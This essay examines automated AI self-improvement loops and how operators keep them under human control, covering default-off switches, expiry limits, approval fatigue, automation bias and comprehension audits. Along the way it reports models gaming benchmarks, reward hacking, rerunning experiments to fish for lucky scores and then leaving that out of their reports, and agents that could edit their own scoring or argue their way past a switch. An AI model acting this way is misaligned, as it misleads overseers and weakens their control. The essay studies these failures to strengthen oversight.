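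The agents cost about $22 an hour, or $18,000 in total, which was not obviously cheaper than people. The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* puts Anthropic's pay for human researchers at $150 an hour. Two of them working eight hours a day for seven days would cost nearly $17,000. The agents made much more progress for similar money, though they also had the human researchers' code to start from.

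There are good reasons not to generalise from the 97%. People had chosen a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. The agents could submit as many answers as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Some also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On new kinds of task, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but 47% in coding, and the second-best method made coding performance worse. When a leading method was tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training systems, it gained half a point, within the noise.

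The transfer problem looks less serious after a follow-up in August. Anthropic had agents work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, and they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on each. Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

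The agents' methods also beat those of 28 human safety researchers, but this is a poor comparison because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas. Anthropic did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training. If they don't, a loop that measures only its own benchmarks would not detect the loss.

### Where the results are weak

All these loops had a score to improve. They seem to do much worse when they have to decide what is worth trying. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two frontier models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a new technique for training language models. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, which neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training, and Claude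 Fable 5 achieved none of it.

Both models reported success, but they had made little real progress and had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out.

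The speed argument depends on the loop saving an hour of review. If a person has to check every result because the write-up may be misleading, that review is still needed and will probably take more than an hour.

The study covers a single technique, and its authors stress how fast the models are improving. But newer models that had probably seen the human method in training still did not fully match it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result. Agents had six days to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected both attempts. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of one budget unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the attempts, which may have made them harsher, but that can't explain the unspent money.

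OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by task, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models. An operator could reasonably let a loop do the monitoring unattended but not write the serving code. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) similarly reports that systems that train on their own output improve where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrade where they can't.

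### Could removing the person make the loop safer?

Part of the case for automation is safety. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they are merged. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past code changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that the engineers who wrote the code had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai.

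This is a strong argument for adding an automated reviewer but a much weaker one for removing the human. The sample contains only bugs that got past the existing checks, so it doesn't show how many bugs people catch that Claude would miss. Accidental bugs are also the easier case, since a model that had hidden a fault on purpose might not report it when reviewing the same code.

Srikanth and colleagues measured how often AIDE²'s agents engaged in reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The rate fell from 55% to 32% over the run, though nobody had asked the loop to reduce it. The engineers' own agent had a rate of 39%, but the test had only 38 cases, so the difference between 32% and 39% is three cases, too few to conclude that the loop builds more honest agents than people do. The fall from 55% is stronger evidence. The final agent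 also repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever one test failed, when it might have exploited the fault. An operator may welcome the repair and still worry that the agent was able to change the script used to score it.

The broader argument is that safety research has to keep up with the work of making models more capable. Wen and colleagues write that there are more promising directions in alignment than people to pursue them. If AI speeds up capabilities work while safety researchers still have to do everything by hand, requiring a person at each step of safety research could make the outcome worse.

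However, the same loops may help capabilities research more than safety research, because they work best when results can be scored. Anthropic itself notes that alignment, unlike capabilities research, often involves "fuzzier" problems that are hard to score. The argument also doesn't require removing people from every step. An agent can run a thousand safety experiments in a sandbox without anyone's approval, and a person can still decide whether to use the winning method on the next model. Anthropic's agents worked in roughly this way, and the company concluded that people should inspect the agents' results and methods.

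### The rival who doesn't wait

Conitzer's game between two developers shows why each may start a loop that both would rather avoid. Anthropic similarly argues that a laboratory that pauses alone would change who leads but accomplish little else, and that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

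That is an argument about stopping, and requiring a signature causes much less delay than stopping. The length of the delay depends on what needs signing. In the ten-hour example, once the software is ten times faster, a rival that skips the review completes 2.1 turns for every one of yours, which could soon be decisive. But if a person approves only the changes that pass the test, as in the AIDE² calculation, the delay is under 4%, or about two weeks in a year. Some races may be close enough for that to matter. Still, METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace with people in control of the process, so keeping them there has evidently not been ruinous.

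No laboratory is likely to give up the agents themselves unless others do too. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

Not all the competitors want to race. The Indian Express reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. The argument about competition hardly applies to most small operators, because an airline that takes an extra day to approve a prompt will not lose its market to a rival.

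### Those who want full automation

A few companies make the unattended loop their whole purpose. Recursive, a start-up led by the AI researcher Richard Socher, launched with $650 million. In its announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company calls recursive self-improvement the "fastest path to superintelligence". It plans to build AI that improves AI and then extend the method to other sciences. When Recursive signed a $410 million computing deal in July, Socher said its advantage would compound "as our research loops run autonomously" (Amazon, 2026).

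Recursive's co-founder Tim Rocktäschel also gives a reason that has little to do with competition, based on the novelist Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier". This is the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to follow or understand. If science is heading there, a loop that waits for human understanding will eventually stop. But past that point people would also be unable to tell whether the loop had gone wrong, so the barrier is at least as good an argument for caution.

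Other researchers are automating science from end to end. Lu and colleagues' AI Scientist (2026), as Srikanth and colleagues summarise it, generates ideas, runs experiments, writes the paper and reviews it in a single pipeline. Since the pipeline includes its own reviewer, no stage requires a person. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* warns that automated researchers produce fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit, much as Owen and Bye found.

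Recursive has promised safety but has not fully explained how it will achieve it. Its World Economic Forum profile describes the goal as "safe, recursive self-improvement". My AI News reports that the company uses rainbow teaming, in which software generates a wide variety of hostile prompts to find those that make a model misbehave. This is a sensible test of a finished model, but a loop that keeps changing the model would have to repeat it after every change. Even then, hostile prompts might not reveal a fault that an agent had planted in the training code.

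OpenAI is more cautious about full recursive self-improvement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company does not know how to achieve it safely and thinks its development should depend on keeping human control. In November, OpenAI added that its progress reports should not be read as a sign that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

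## What do default-off settings and operator activation achieve?

The easiest way to keep a person in control of a loop is to ship it off by default, so that it does nothing until someone deliberately enables it. How much control this gives depends on how long the permission lasts and what it covers.

### Five states

Engineers would describe the control as a state machine, a list of the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it between them. A loop is disabled when nobody has authorised it. Once somebody has, it is enabled, though it may have nothing to do yet, like the airline's agent waiting for a week of failed conversations. It is running while it proposes and tests changes, paused if something halts it partway, and expired once its permission runs out.

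| From | To | Who or what may cause the move |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | Enabled | An authorised person |
| Enabled | Running | The software, when there is work to do and the limits allow it |
| Running | Paused | An authorised person, a monitor or the loop itself |
| Paused | Running | An authorised person, or a timer for pauses that the operator has listed as harmless |
| Enabled, running or paused | Expired | A clock or a counter |
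| Expired | Enabled | An authorised person, who sets new limits |
| Any state | Disabled | An authorised person |

Software may always move the loop toward stopping, but only a person can give it new authority. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes the same asymmetry for personal agents. A change that cuts an agent's authority can take effect at once, while one that expands it has to go through the owner. Yang has published a design rather than a working system, so there are no results to judge it by.

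If permission to run expires, an operator must renew it each time for the loop to continue. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggested making agents "time out" periodically until a person reviews and reauthorises them, so that none runs unsupervised for longer than intended.

A pause also has to remain in effect after a restart. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, reorganises its long-term memory every night at three. According to OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, if the operator pauses that job, the job stays paused when the software restarts and checks its schedule.

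These controls don't work if the loop can edit the switch, the clock, the spending counter or the list of authorised people. Even without malice, a loop might raise its own budget, because a bigger budget usually helps it find a higher score. Yang would put these controls under a separate administrator's account, and on a separate machine for high-risk systems. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a working research agent that follows a similar rule. Its prompts, tools and anything else it may legitimately change are in an editable part called the genome, while anything that would let it change its own grade is in a kernel it cannot write to. The kernel rejects any proposal that would alter even one byte of the kernel's files.

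That separation is harder to achieve at a frontier laboratory. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so agents may well have written parts of the switch too. The protected area then has to include the systems that review and deploy code. An agent could also get around the switch through people. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent barred from an action could email someone and persuade them to take it. A loop that can write to the manager can likewise argue for an extension.

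### Goals the system may store but not pursue

A switch can also control which goals the loop pursues. A default-disabled goal is one that the system may record or suggest but may not act on until an operator enables it. Suppose the airline's agent notices that similar customers get very different refunds, and it suggests reducing the average refund as a new goal. The software can store the suggestion with the conversations that led to it, but it may not test any prompts against that goal until the manager agrees.

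The stored goal has to be inert, and the surest way to ensure this is to keep it where the agent doesn't look for instructions. When OpenClaw's agent drafts a skill (a file of instructions for a recurring job), the software saves the draft as PROPOSAL.md, and the agent does not run it until approval turns it into SKILL.md. *EvoAgent* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a user's profile. The software adds facts that the user states immediately, but a correction that it infers from several conversations remains a suggestion until the user confirms it.

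Enabling a goal is different from approving a change. Once the manager enables "reduce the average refund", the loop could make fifty edits without further approval. A manager who instead approves each edit might accept ten that look reasonable individually without noticing that together they make refunds harder to get. An operator worried about both problems needs to approve both the goals and the individual edits.

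Yang would let an agent adopt some goals by itself. Each must stay within the aims the owner has already set, add no permissions, have a measurable result and a limit on time or money, and be reversible. Reducing the average refund meets the last four conditions because it needs no new permissions, the airline can measure it, the trial could last a month, and the old prompt is still on file. Only the first condition might stop it, but someone could argue that smaller refunds are a narrower version of handling refunds well. So that condition most needs a person's judgement.

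### A sample configuration

The airline's manager might enable the loop before going on holiday, with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Enabled by | The customer-service manager, by name |
| Scope | The refunds paragraph of the prompt |
| Time limit | 14 days |
| Spending limit | $300 of model use |
| Cap on changes | Five accepted changes |
| Missing information | Stop if the verifier, the audit trail, the old prompt or the spending counter is unavailable |

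Suppose the loop runs two rounds a day at $10 a round, and one round in four produces a change that passes the test. It will make its fifth change after about 20 rounds, on day ten, having spent $200. It then expires with four days and $100 left. If each change has a 1% chance of containing a hidden fault, as in the earlier example, the chance that all five are sound is 95%, compared with 60% for fifty changes.

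Expiry stops the loop, but the five changes it made stay live until the manager returns. Similarly, if a user turns off OpenClaw's learning during a review, the review makes no further changes, but according to OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, those it has already made remain, each with a saved earlier version. An operator who wants expiry to restore the old prompt has to ask for that separately.

The spending limit covers only what the loop spends, and its mistakes may cost much more. If one of the changes made the agent accept every report of a cancelled flight without checking, and ten people a day falsely claimed $250 each, the airline would lose $2,500 a day while the loop stayed within its $300 limit. The airline also needs a limit on what the agent can pay out.

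Even a loop's spending can exceed its budget. One of Ganesan's agents spent $7.15 in 40 minutes and pushed a session with a $10 budget to $13.88, because the budget stopped new runs from starting but let the current one finish. Ganesan then added a cap on each run, $4 by default, which the software checks before every call to the model. With two agents running at once, a $10 session could still end at about $18 if both started just before the budget ran out.

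Engineers say a system "fails closed" when it treats missing information as a reason to stop. Yang applies this rule to missing policies, expired credentials, incomplete audit records and uncertain test results. It's easy to miss a case. In the small open-source project described in knuckles-team's *Enabling Autonomous Evolution*, a change can't go live if the software that enforces the policy fails. But another check, which compares the system's abilities before and after a change, never blocks anything if its tests are absent, so if someone misplaced the tests, changes could continue without that check.

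Failing closed can also keep a loop stopped long after the fault is fixed. A ten-minute fault in the audit trail on day two could leave the airline's loop idle for the rest of the holiday. OpenClaw ends some pauses automatically. When a model provider refuses requests because there are too many, OpenClaw waits 15 minutes before reviewing again, and up to an hour if the problem persists. That seems reasonable for congestion, but it would be a bad way to handle a missing audit trail if the loop could then resume without one.

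### Why ship it switched off?

If a loop ships disabled, someone has to find a reason to start it, whereas if it ships enabled, someone has to discover that it exists and then find a reason to stop it, perhaps after it has made several changes. The default sets the burden of proof, which matters most when evidence is scarce, because whoever bears it will then usually lose the argument.

Shipping the loop disabled also makes accidents less likely. An engineer might copy the airline's software to a test server and forget about it. If the loop were enabled by default, it would keep spending money there and might still have credentials for real bookings.

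Knuckles-team calls making a group of agents autonomous "a deployment decision", for the operator rather than the library's developers to make. Its software has separate switches for proposing changes and for promoting them to active use, both off by default. The guide recommends watching the proposals for a few cycles before considering turning on promotion. One loop is on by default, but it can only make proposals. It turns unusual performance readings into topics for later work without calling a language model.

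Activation can also put a name on record. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one human entity, meaning a person, company or other legal body, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. For the record to serve that purpose, it has to name such an entity. Where several agents work together, OpenClaw's software won't create the nightly memory job until someone names an owner, but that owner is one of the agents. The name therefore identifies which agent does the work, but not who is accountable for it.

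### A default that changed sides

A default protects people only while the vendor keeps it. In an early version of OpenClaw's documentation page *Skill workshop plugin*, the feature that lets the agent write its own skills was experimental and disabled by default. The page recommended automatic writing only in trusted workspaces, after reviewing the agent's proposals. In an earlier version of the self-learning page, learning was also off by default, and no learned procedure took effect until an operator applied it.

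The release notes for OpenClaw *v2026.8.1* mention upkeep "when automatic learning is enabled", which suggests that learning was still optional. By version 2026.10.4, according to the unofficial guide *Skill Workshop*, learning was on by default and the agent edited its own skills without asking. Direct edits in that release didn't create a snapshot for rollback. The next beta, on 15 October, kept a previous version of every changed skill but removed the option to approve changes first. The current documentation lists that option, so OpenClaw seems to have restored it. The nightly memory job has also gone from opt-in to on by default.

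If an operator had chosen to approve proposals, the beta's upgrade tool turned learning off rather than letting it run without approval. This fails closed, but silently, according to the guide. An operator who had never touched the setting may be less well protected, because in most software a missing value takes the installed version's default. Anyone who relies on a loop being off should write "off" in the configuration and check it after an upgrade.

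Other vendors have moved in the same direction with agents' ordinary actions. Anthropic announced in *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) that auto mode, which asks the user for permission less often, had become the default in its coding tool Claude Code.

These cases show how vendors set defaults, but they don't measure how strongly a default affects what operators do. If nearly everyone enables the loop during installation, shipping it disabled creates a record of who turned it on but prompts little thought about whether to do so. If most operators never open the settings, the default determines whether the loop runs for most of them, and OpenClaw's reversal matters far more than any warning on the page. Without figures on how many operators change the setting, it's hard to know which is closer to the truth.

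Expiry makes routine enabling less of a problem, but only if renewals are infrequent. Shavit and colleagues warn that people who have to approve many things quickly give less thought to each. A manager who must renew the airline's loop every hour will soon renew it without looking. A cap of five changes may work better than a short time limit, because the manager would then usually have changes to review at each renewal.

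### What a switch cannot catch

The Infinity Machine shows how much can go wrong after an operator properly activates a system. Ganesan built it for problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a quantum circuit with fewer gates. Normally an agent may propose a new evaluator, the program that scores the answers, but the evaluator has no effect until a person approves it. Since an evaluator defines what counts as better, a proposed evaluator is in effect a new goal that is off by default.

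In autonomous mode, three checks replace the person:

1. The kernel runs the evaluator on cases with known answers.
2. A separate agent tries to construct false solutions that the evaluator would accept, and the kernel runs each of them through it.
3. After the search, an agent that has never seen the evaluator writes its own checker and tests the best answer.

Ganesan launched this mode three times on 26 October 2026, with a $30 limit each time, and did not intervene. The runs cost between $7.59 and $9.97 each and equalled existing records without beating any. In the first run, the agent that chose the problem had taken 215 as the record to beat, but the auditing agent, which performs the second check, found that others had already reached 223. Without the audit, the system would probably have announced a discovery that somebody else had already made.

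The second run looked for a shorter sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 31 inputs in order. The record was 180 comparisons, and fewer is better. But the agent that wrote the task reversed the ends of the scoring range. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored about 0.45, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.36. All three checks missed the error because they tested whether the evaluator recognised valid networks, not whether it gave better ones higher scores. No agent found a network of 179, so the mistake did no harm. If one had, the final report would have omitted it and presented a worse network with a higher score.

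The operator had started that run deliberately, and it finished well under its budget, so the switch and the limits both worked. But neither could show whether the goal was set in the right direction. A person approving the evaluator might have noticed the error, though this is far from certain. On an earlier chip-design task, Ganesan had reversed a score by hand and caught the mistake after launch but before any agent had begun work.

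The third run broke the rule about missing information by continuing when a loop that fails closed would have stopped. Two literature services refused the agents' requests because they had sent too many, so neither the agent choosing the problem nor the auditor could fully check that the record was current. The system went ahead based on a single published table and disclosed this in its report.

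The system has stricter rules for changes to itself. An edit may touch at most 12 files and lower performance by no more than a small margin, and the new version may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the old one. If the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the change for a person to review, since such a large jump may mean that the agent has found a way to cheat. The gate has made only one real decision, which was to reject four lessons that the system had written for itself because they doubled the cost, although they raised the score from 0.927 to 0.944. There is therefore little evidence yet on how well these limits work.

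### A loop that is on but can do very little

By contrast, *Automatic improvements*, from the beta agent platform Ódinn, describes a loop that is on by default but can only make adjustments from a fixed list. The loop searches the audit history for repeated failures and has a language model assess them. If a model provider has repeated brief failures, for example, the loop may change how often the software retries. It saves the previous configuration with each change, and the operator can restore it or turn the loop off with a single command.

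The loop cannot disable safeguards, grant permissions, install anything, change credentials or edit code. The language model can improve the wording and priority of a proposal, but ordinary code determines whether the action is on the list of permitted actions. This makes the worst case much easier to work out in advance. If the list had five settings with four permitted values each, the loop could reach only 4⁵, or 1,024, configurations, and the vendor could test every one before release, which would be impossible for a loop that rewrites a page of prose.

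Such a loop may well be safer than a default-off one with no limits. Suppose a fraction p of operators enable the unlimited loop, and it does average harm H to each of them. Across all operators, the average harm is pH. If everyone runs the limited loop and it does average harm h, the limited loop is safer whenever

h < pH

Suppose an unlimited loop ships disabled, 30% of operators would enable it, and it would cost each of them $1,000 a year. That averages $300 per operator, so a limited loop that ships enabled is safer if it costs each operator less than $300 a year. Shipping the limited loop disabled would reduce its harm by a further 70% if the same share of operators enabled it, but most operators would then lose the benefit of a few sensible retries. For adjustments this small, that seems not worth it.

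The comparison depends on keeping h small, which Ódinn does by listing every permitted adjustment beforehand. A laboratory can do the same for settings such as how often to restart a failed training run, but not for a loop that rewrites the training method itself, because that loop is meant to find changes nobody has thought to list.

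## Does a person's approval catch bad changes?

When nobody can list the safe changes beforehand, the usual alternative is to have a person approve each change. The earlier calculation about compounding faults assumed that the reviewer catches four faults in five, which is far too high in some settings.

A reviewer can miss a fault by not reading the change that contains it, or by reading the change and not recognising the fault. If c is the share of changes that reviewers read, and d is the chance that they recognise a fault in a change they read, review catches c × d of all faults. Fast loops lower c, and d is lower when reviewers are tired, trusting or out of practice.

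### Two hundred changes a day

A loop that makes 200 changes a day, each needing 15 minutes to read, creates 50 hours of reading. That would take more than six people working eight hours each and doing nothing else. Suppose the operator has one reviewer, who reads 20 changes picked at random, and four of the 200 are faulty. The chance that the sample contains none of the four is

(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.65

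So the reviewer has about a 35% chance of seeing at least one faulty change, and about a 29% chance of catching one if they recognise four in five of the faulty changes they see. To have a 90% chance of seeing at least one, they would have to read 87 changes, which would take nearly 22 hours.

Sampling is much better at revealing that a loop has gone wrong than at stopping individual bad changes. If the loop keeps making four faulty changes a day, there is an 88% chance that at least one will turn up in the sample within five days. By then the loop will have made 20 faulty changes, of which the reviewer will have seen roughly two. That may be acceptable if the operator can trace and undo the other 18.

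The airline's loop proposes perhaps one new sentence a week, so the manager can spend an hour reviewing it. For an operator that small, how well approval catches bad changes depends almost entirely on whether the manager would recognise a bad sentence.

### Approving out of habit

Claude Code used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Careful users might also approve nearly all of them. If only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them, so they can be critical when they stop to read. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls careless approval "approval fatigue".

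Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

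Requiring a person's approval on top of the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier missed 116 commands, and people caught six of those. People would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's.

Anthropic published these figures to justify removing the prompts, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't risking their own code, and people may take more care with their own servers. They were checking one-line commands in a long stream of harmless ones, whereas proposed changes to a training program arrive less often and take longer to read. I wouldn't use 13.6% as an estimate of the share of faults an engineer finds in a careful code review. It does show that a click of approval can be weak evidence that a change is safe, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes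 to production systems themselves.

### What happened in the cockpit

Psychologists were studying this problem, which they call automation bias, decades before coding agents existed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. People may follow the system even when other information contradicts it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events but failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the researchers had told them that the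 aid could be wrong and the instruments were always right.

Overestimating the aid doesn't explain this, since the students thought it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who had the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to 89 events out of 100, against 84 for those without it. An automatic check could similarly improve a reviewer's overall results while making the reviewer worse at finding the faults the check misses. If the check already handles the other faults, the reviewer is there to find the ones it misses.

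In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some had orders to verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" on the screen each time. None of this significantly reduced either kind of error. Teaching students about automation bias cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to do, which may have weakened the test of whether a second person helps, though most code reviewers have other work too.

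Writing a manager's name on a loop's activation record establishes who must answer for a bad change, but it may not make the manager read more closely. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and commercial pilots on simulated flights checked the automation more often and made fewer errors when they felt accountable for how they used it. But in the study of pilots described in *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues), imposing accountability made no significant difference. Only the pilots who said they felt accountable did better, and they may have been more careful to begin with.

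### Can the reviewer still understand the change?

Reviewers need to understand the code as well as pay attention to it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher and early developer of Lean, software for checking mathematical proofs, barely looks at raw code any more. Selsam's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* describes this and warns, in another passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work that models drive. The other OpenAI researcher they quote, who writes under the name roon, thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

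These few individuals' accounts don't show how common the experience is, but people outside the frontier laboratories have similar complaints. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), an interview study of people who build coding agents, calls the problem "comprehension debt", meaning that a team accepts working code before anyone can explain or safely modify it. One participant said that when you later want to restructure such code, "you have no way to begin".

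In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a job can make it harder to oversee, partly because people lose skills they no longer practise but need most when the automation fails. A reviewer who has stopped writing code may similarly lose the skills needed to spot a bad change.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a related question, whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

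The group with AI scored 17% lower, according to Shen and Tamkin, and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Four developers had it write everything, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only conceptual questions, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86% after 24 minutes. These groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so better learners may have picked the better methods. The experiment also covered only an hour of learning, so it can't show whether a senior engineer who already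 knows a system gradually forgets it. It also didn't measure how many bad changes these developers would have caught.

Still, poor reviews could make later reviews worse. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about the subject, describes a cycle in which heavy volumes of AI-written code lead to shallow reviews, so reviewers learn less about the code and review the next changes less well. This theory is based on opinions, not measurements, but the results on learning make it plausible.

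### Testing the approver

Bodkin and colleagues regard approval without understanding as meaningless, so they think a laboratory can honour the Beijing red line only if its people understand what they approve. They propose comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor questions the people responsible for a piece of research, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis.

The auditors work inside the laboratory for months, learning its systems and following its projects. They choose a contribution, such as a new training method or a finished experiment, because it is important, because it shows signs of thin review, or at random. They study it without telling the team. Then they call a meeting at short notice, which might last ninety minutes. The team may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or to answer questions. Different people can answer on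 different points, so long as somebody responsible understands each important one. The required depth depends on the subject:

| Tier | Subjects | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, how the team did the work | A thorough understanding |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of the results | Good familiarity and appropriate care |
| Limited | The model's internals, the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry in general understands |

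The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and one critical gap is enough to fail. After a failure, the team pauses development of that contribution, and the laboratory stops releasing anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors verify a fix. The restrictions stay in place during an appeal. A team that doesn't hold the meeting in time faces the same restrictions until it does. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release, and the laboratory has to roll back the affected releases.

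In a fictional example from the paper, an auditor examines a team's software, which trains many versions of a model and automatically promotes the one with the best score. The team lead says that a run which stops early drops out of the ranking, but the code fills in the run's missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. People had reviewed every change to the software, and all its tests had passed. The team fails the audit because nobody can say whether the wrong version has ever been promoted.

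In a second example, a team passes despite a flawed analysis, because the engineer can explain what they did and which question they left open. An audit therefore checks whether anyone was in a position to judge a change, not whether the change is sound. The bottom tier also leaves a large gap for loops that change a model's weights, since a team could pass without knowing why the new weights make the model behave as it does. The auditors could hardly require that explanation, because nobody else can give it either.

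Comprehension audits are still only a proposal, and no one has tested their grading rules on a real team. People may cram for an audit, although short notice and follow-up questions make that harder. Auditors are supposed to judge what the team understood when it approved the work, which is difficult to establish afterwards. A ban on AI answers also needs enforcing. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for access or income also have a reason to be lenient.

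Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors three months (about 1,000 hours, or 45 per audit), plus 150 hours of staff time. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, which would occupy eight auditors for three months. They concede that if a pilot found no problems, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too weak to show that they didn't.

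### Is review getting thinner?

To see whether review is declining, Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests in 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. A pull request is a proposed change that other programmers can comment on before it joins the shared code. The researchers compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They treated accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter as a separate group, which they call fleet operators.

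| | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pull requests reviewed by another person** | | |
| No detected AI use | about 78% | 79% |
| Detected AI use | none detected | 71% |
| Fleet operators | about 50% | 20% |
| **Human comments per 1,000 lines of reviewed code** | | |
| No detected AI use | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Detected AI use | none detected | 1.44 |

People outside the fleets were still reviewing most pull requests, but they wrote less than half as many comments per line. Much of the fall in human review of fleet operators' pull requests came from projects that were not active throughout the study. In the projects that were, people still reviewed 44% of these pull requests in June 2026.

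Comments per line are a rough proxy for attention, and the monthly data suggest a less dramatic change. Among reviewed pull requests with no detected AI use, the average length rose from about 370 lines to 600, while the average number of comments fell from about 1.45 to 1.10. Most of the decline in comments per line therefore comes from longer pull requests, and the rest from reviewers writing about a quarter fewer comments on each. Some of the extra lines may need little comment, because the count includes automatically generated files. Reviewers may also discuss code elsewhere, or find less to criticise. But if they really are writing fewer comments on much longer changes, it's hard to believe they are reading each line as carefully as before.

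Some AI use also goes undetected because some tools leave no trace, and practices inside a frontier laboratory may be quite different from those in public projects. The data are good evidence that reviewers face more code per change, but weaker evidence that they understand less of it. The data also don't measure how many faults got through.

### Making approval worth more

An operator could ask for fewer approvals and reserve them for decisions that matter more. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who runs Claude without permission prompts for all of Kai's own coding. When Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on Kai's behalf, Kai turns the prompts back on and checks each item. The higher rejection rate for plans also suggests that people engage more with larger decisions, though they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because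 they see a danger.

Asking people to review fewer changes saves time, but someone has to decide which changes they see, and a dangerous change left out by mistake gets no review. Fewer requests may not raise the catch rate much, either. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue had built up. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same reviewers catch more faults in a loop's changes when they have ten to read instead of 200.

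Sampling 20 of each day's 200 changes takes five hours, less time than reading them all, but it lets 90% through unread. It suits edits that the operator can trace and reverse, but gives very little protection against a change that could leak a model's weights, because that change has only a one-in-ten chance of being read.

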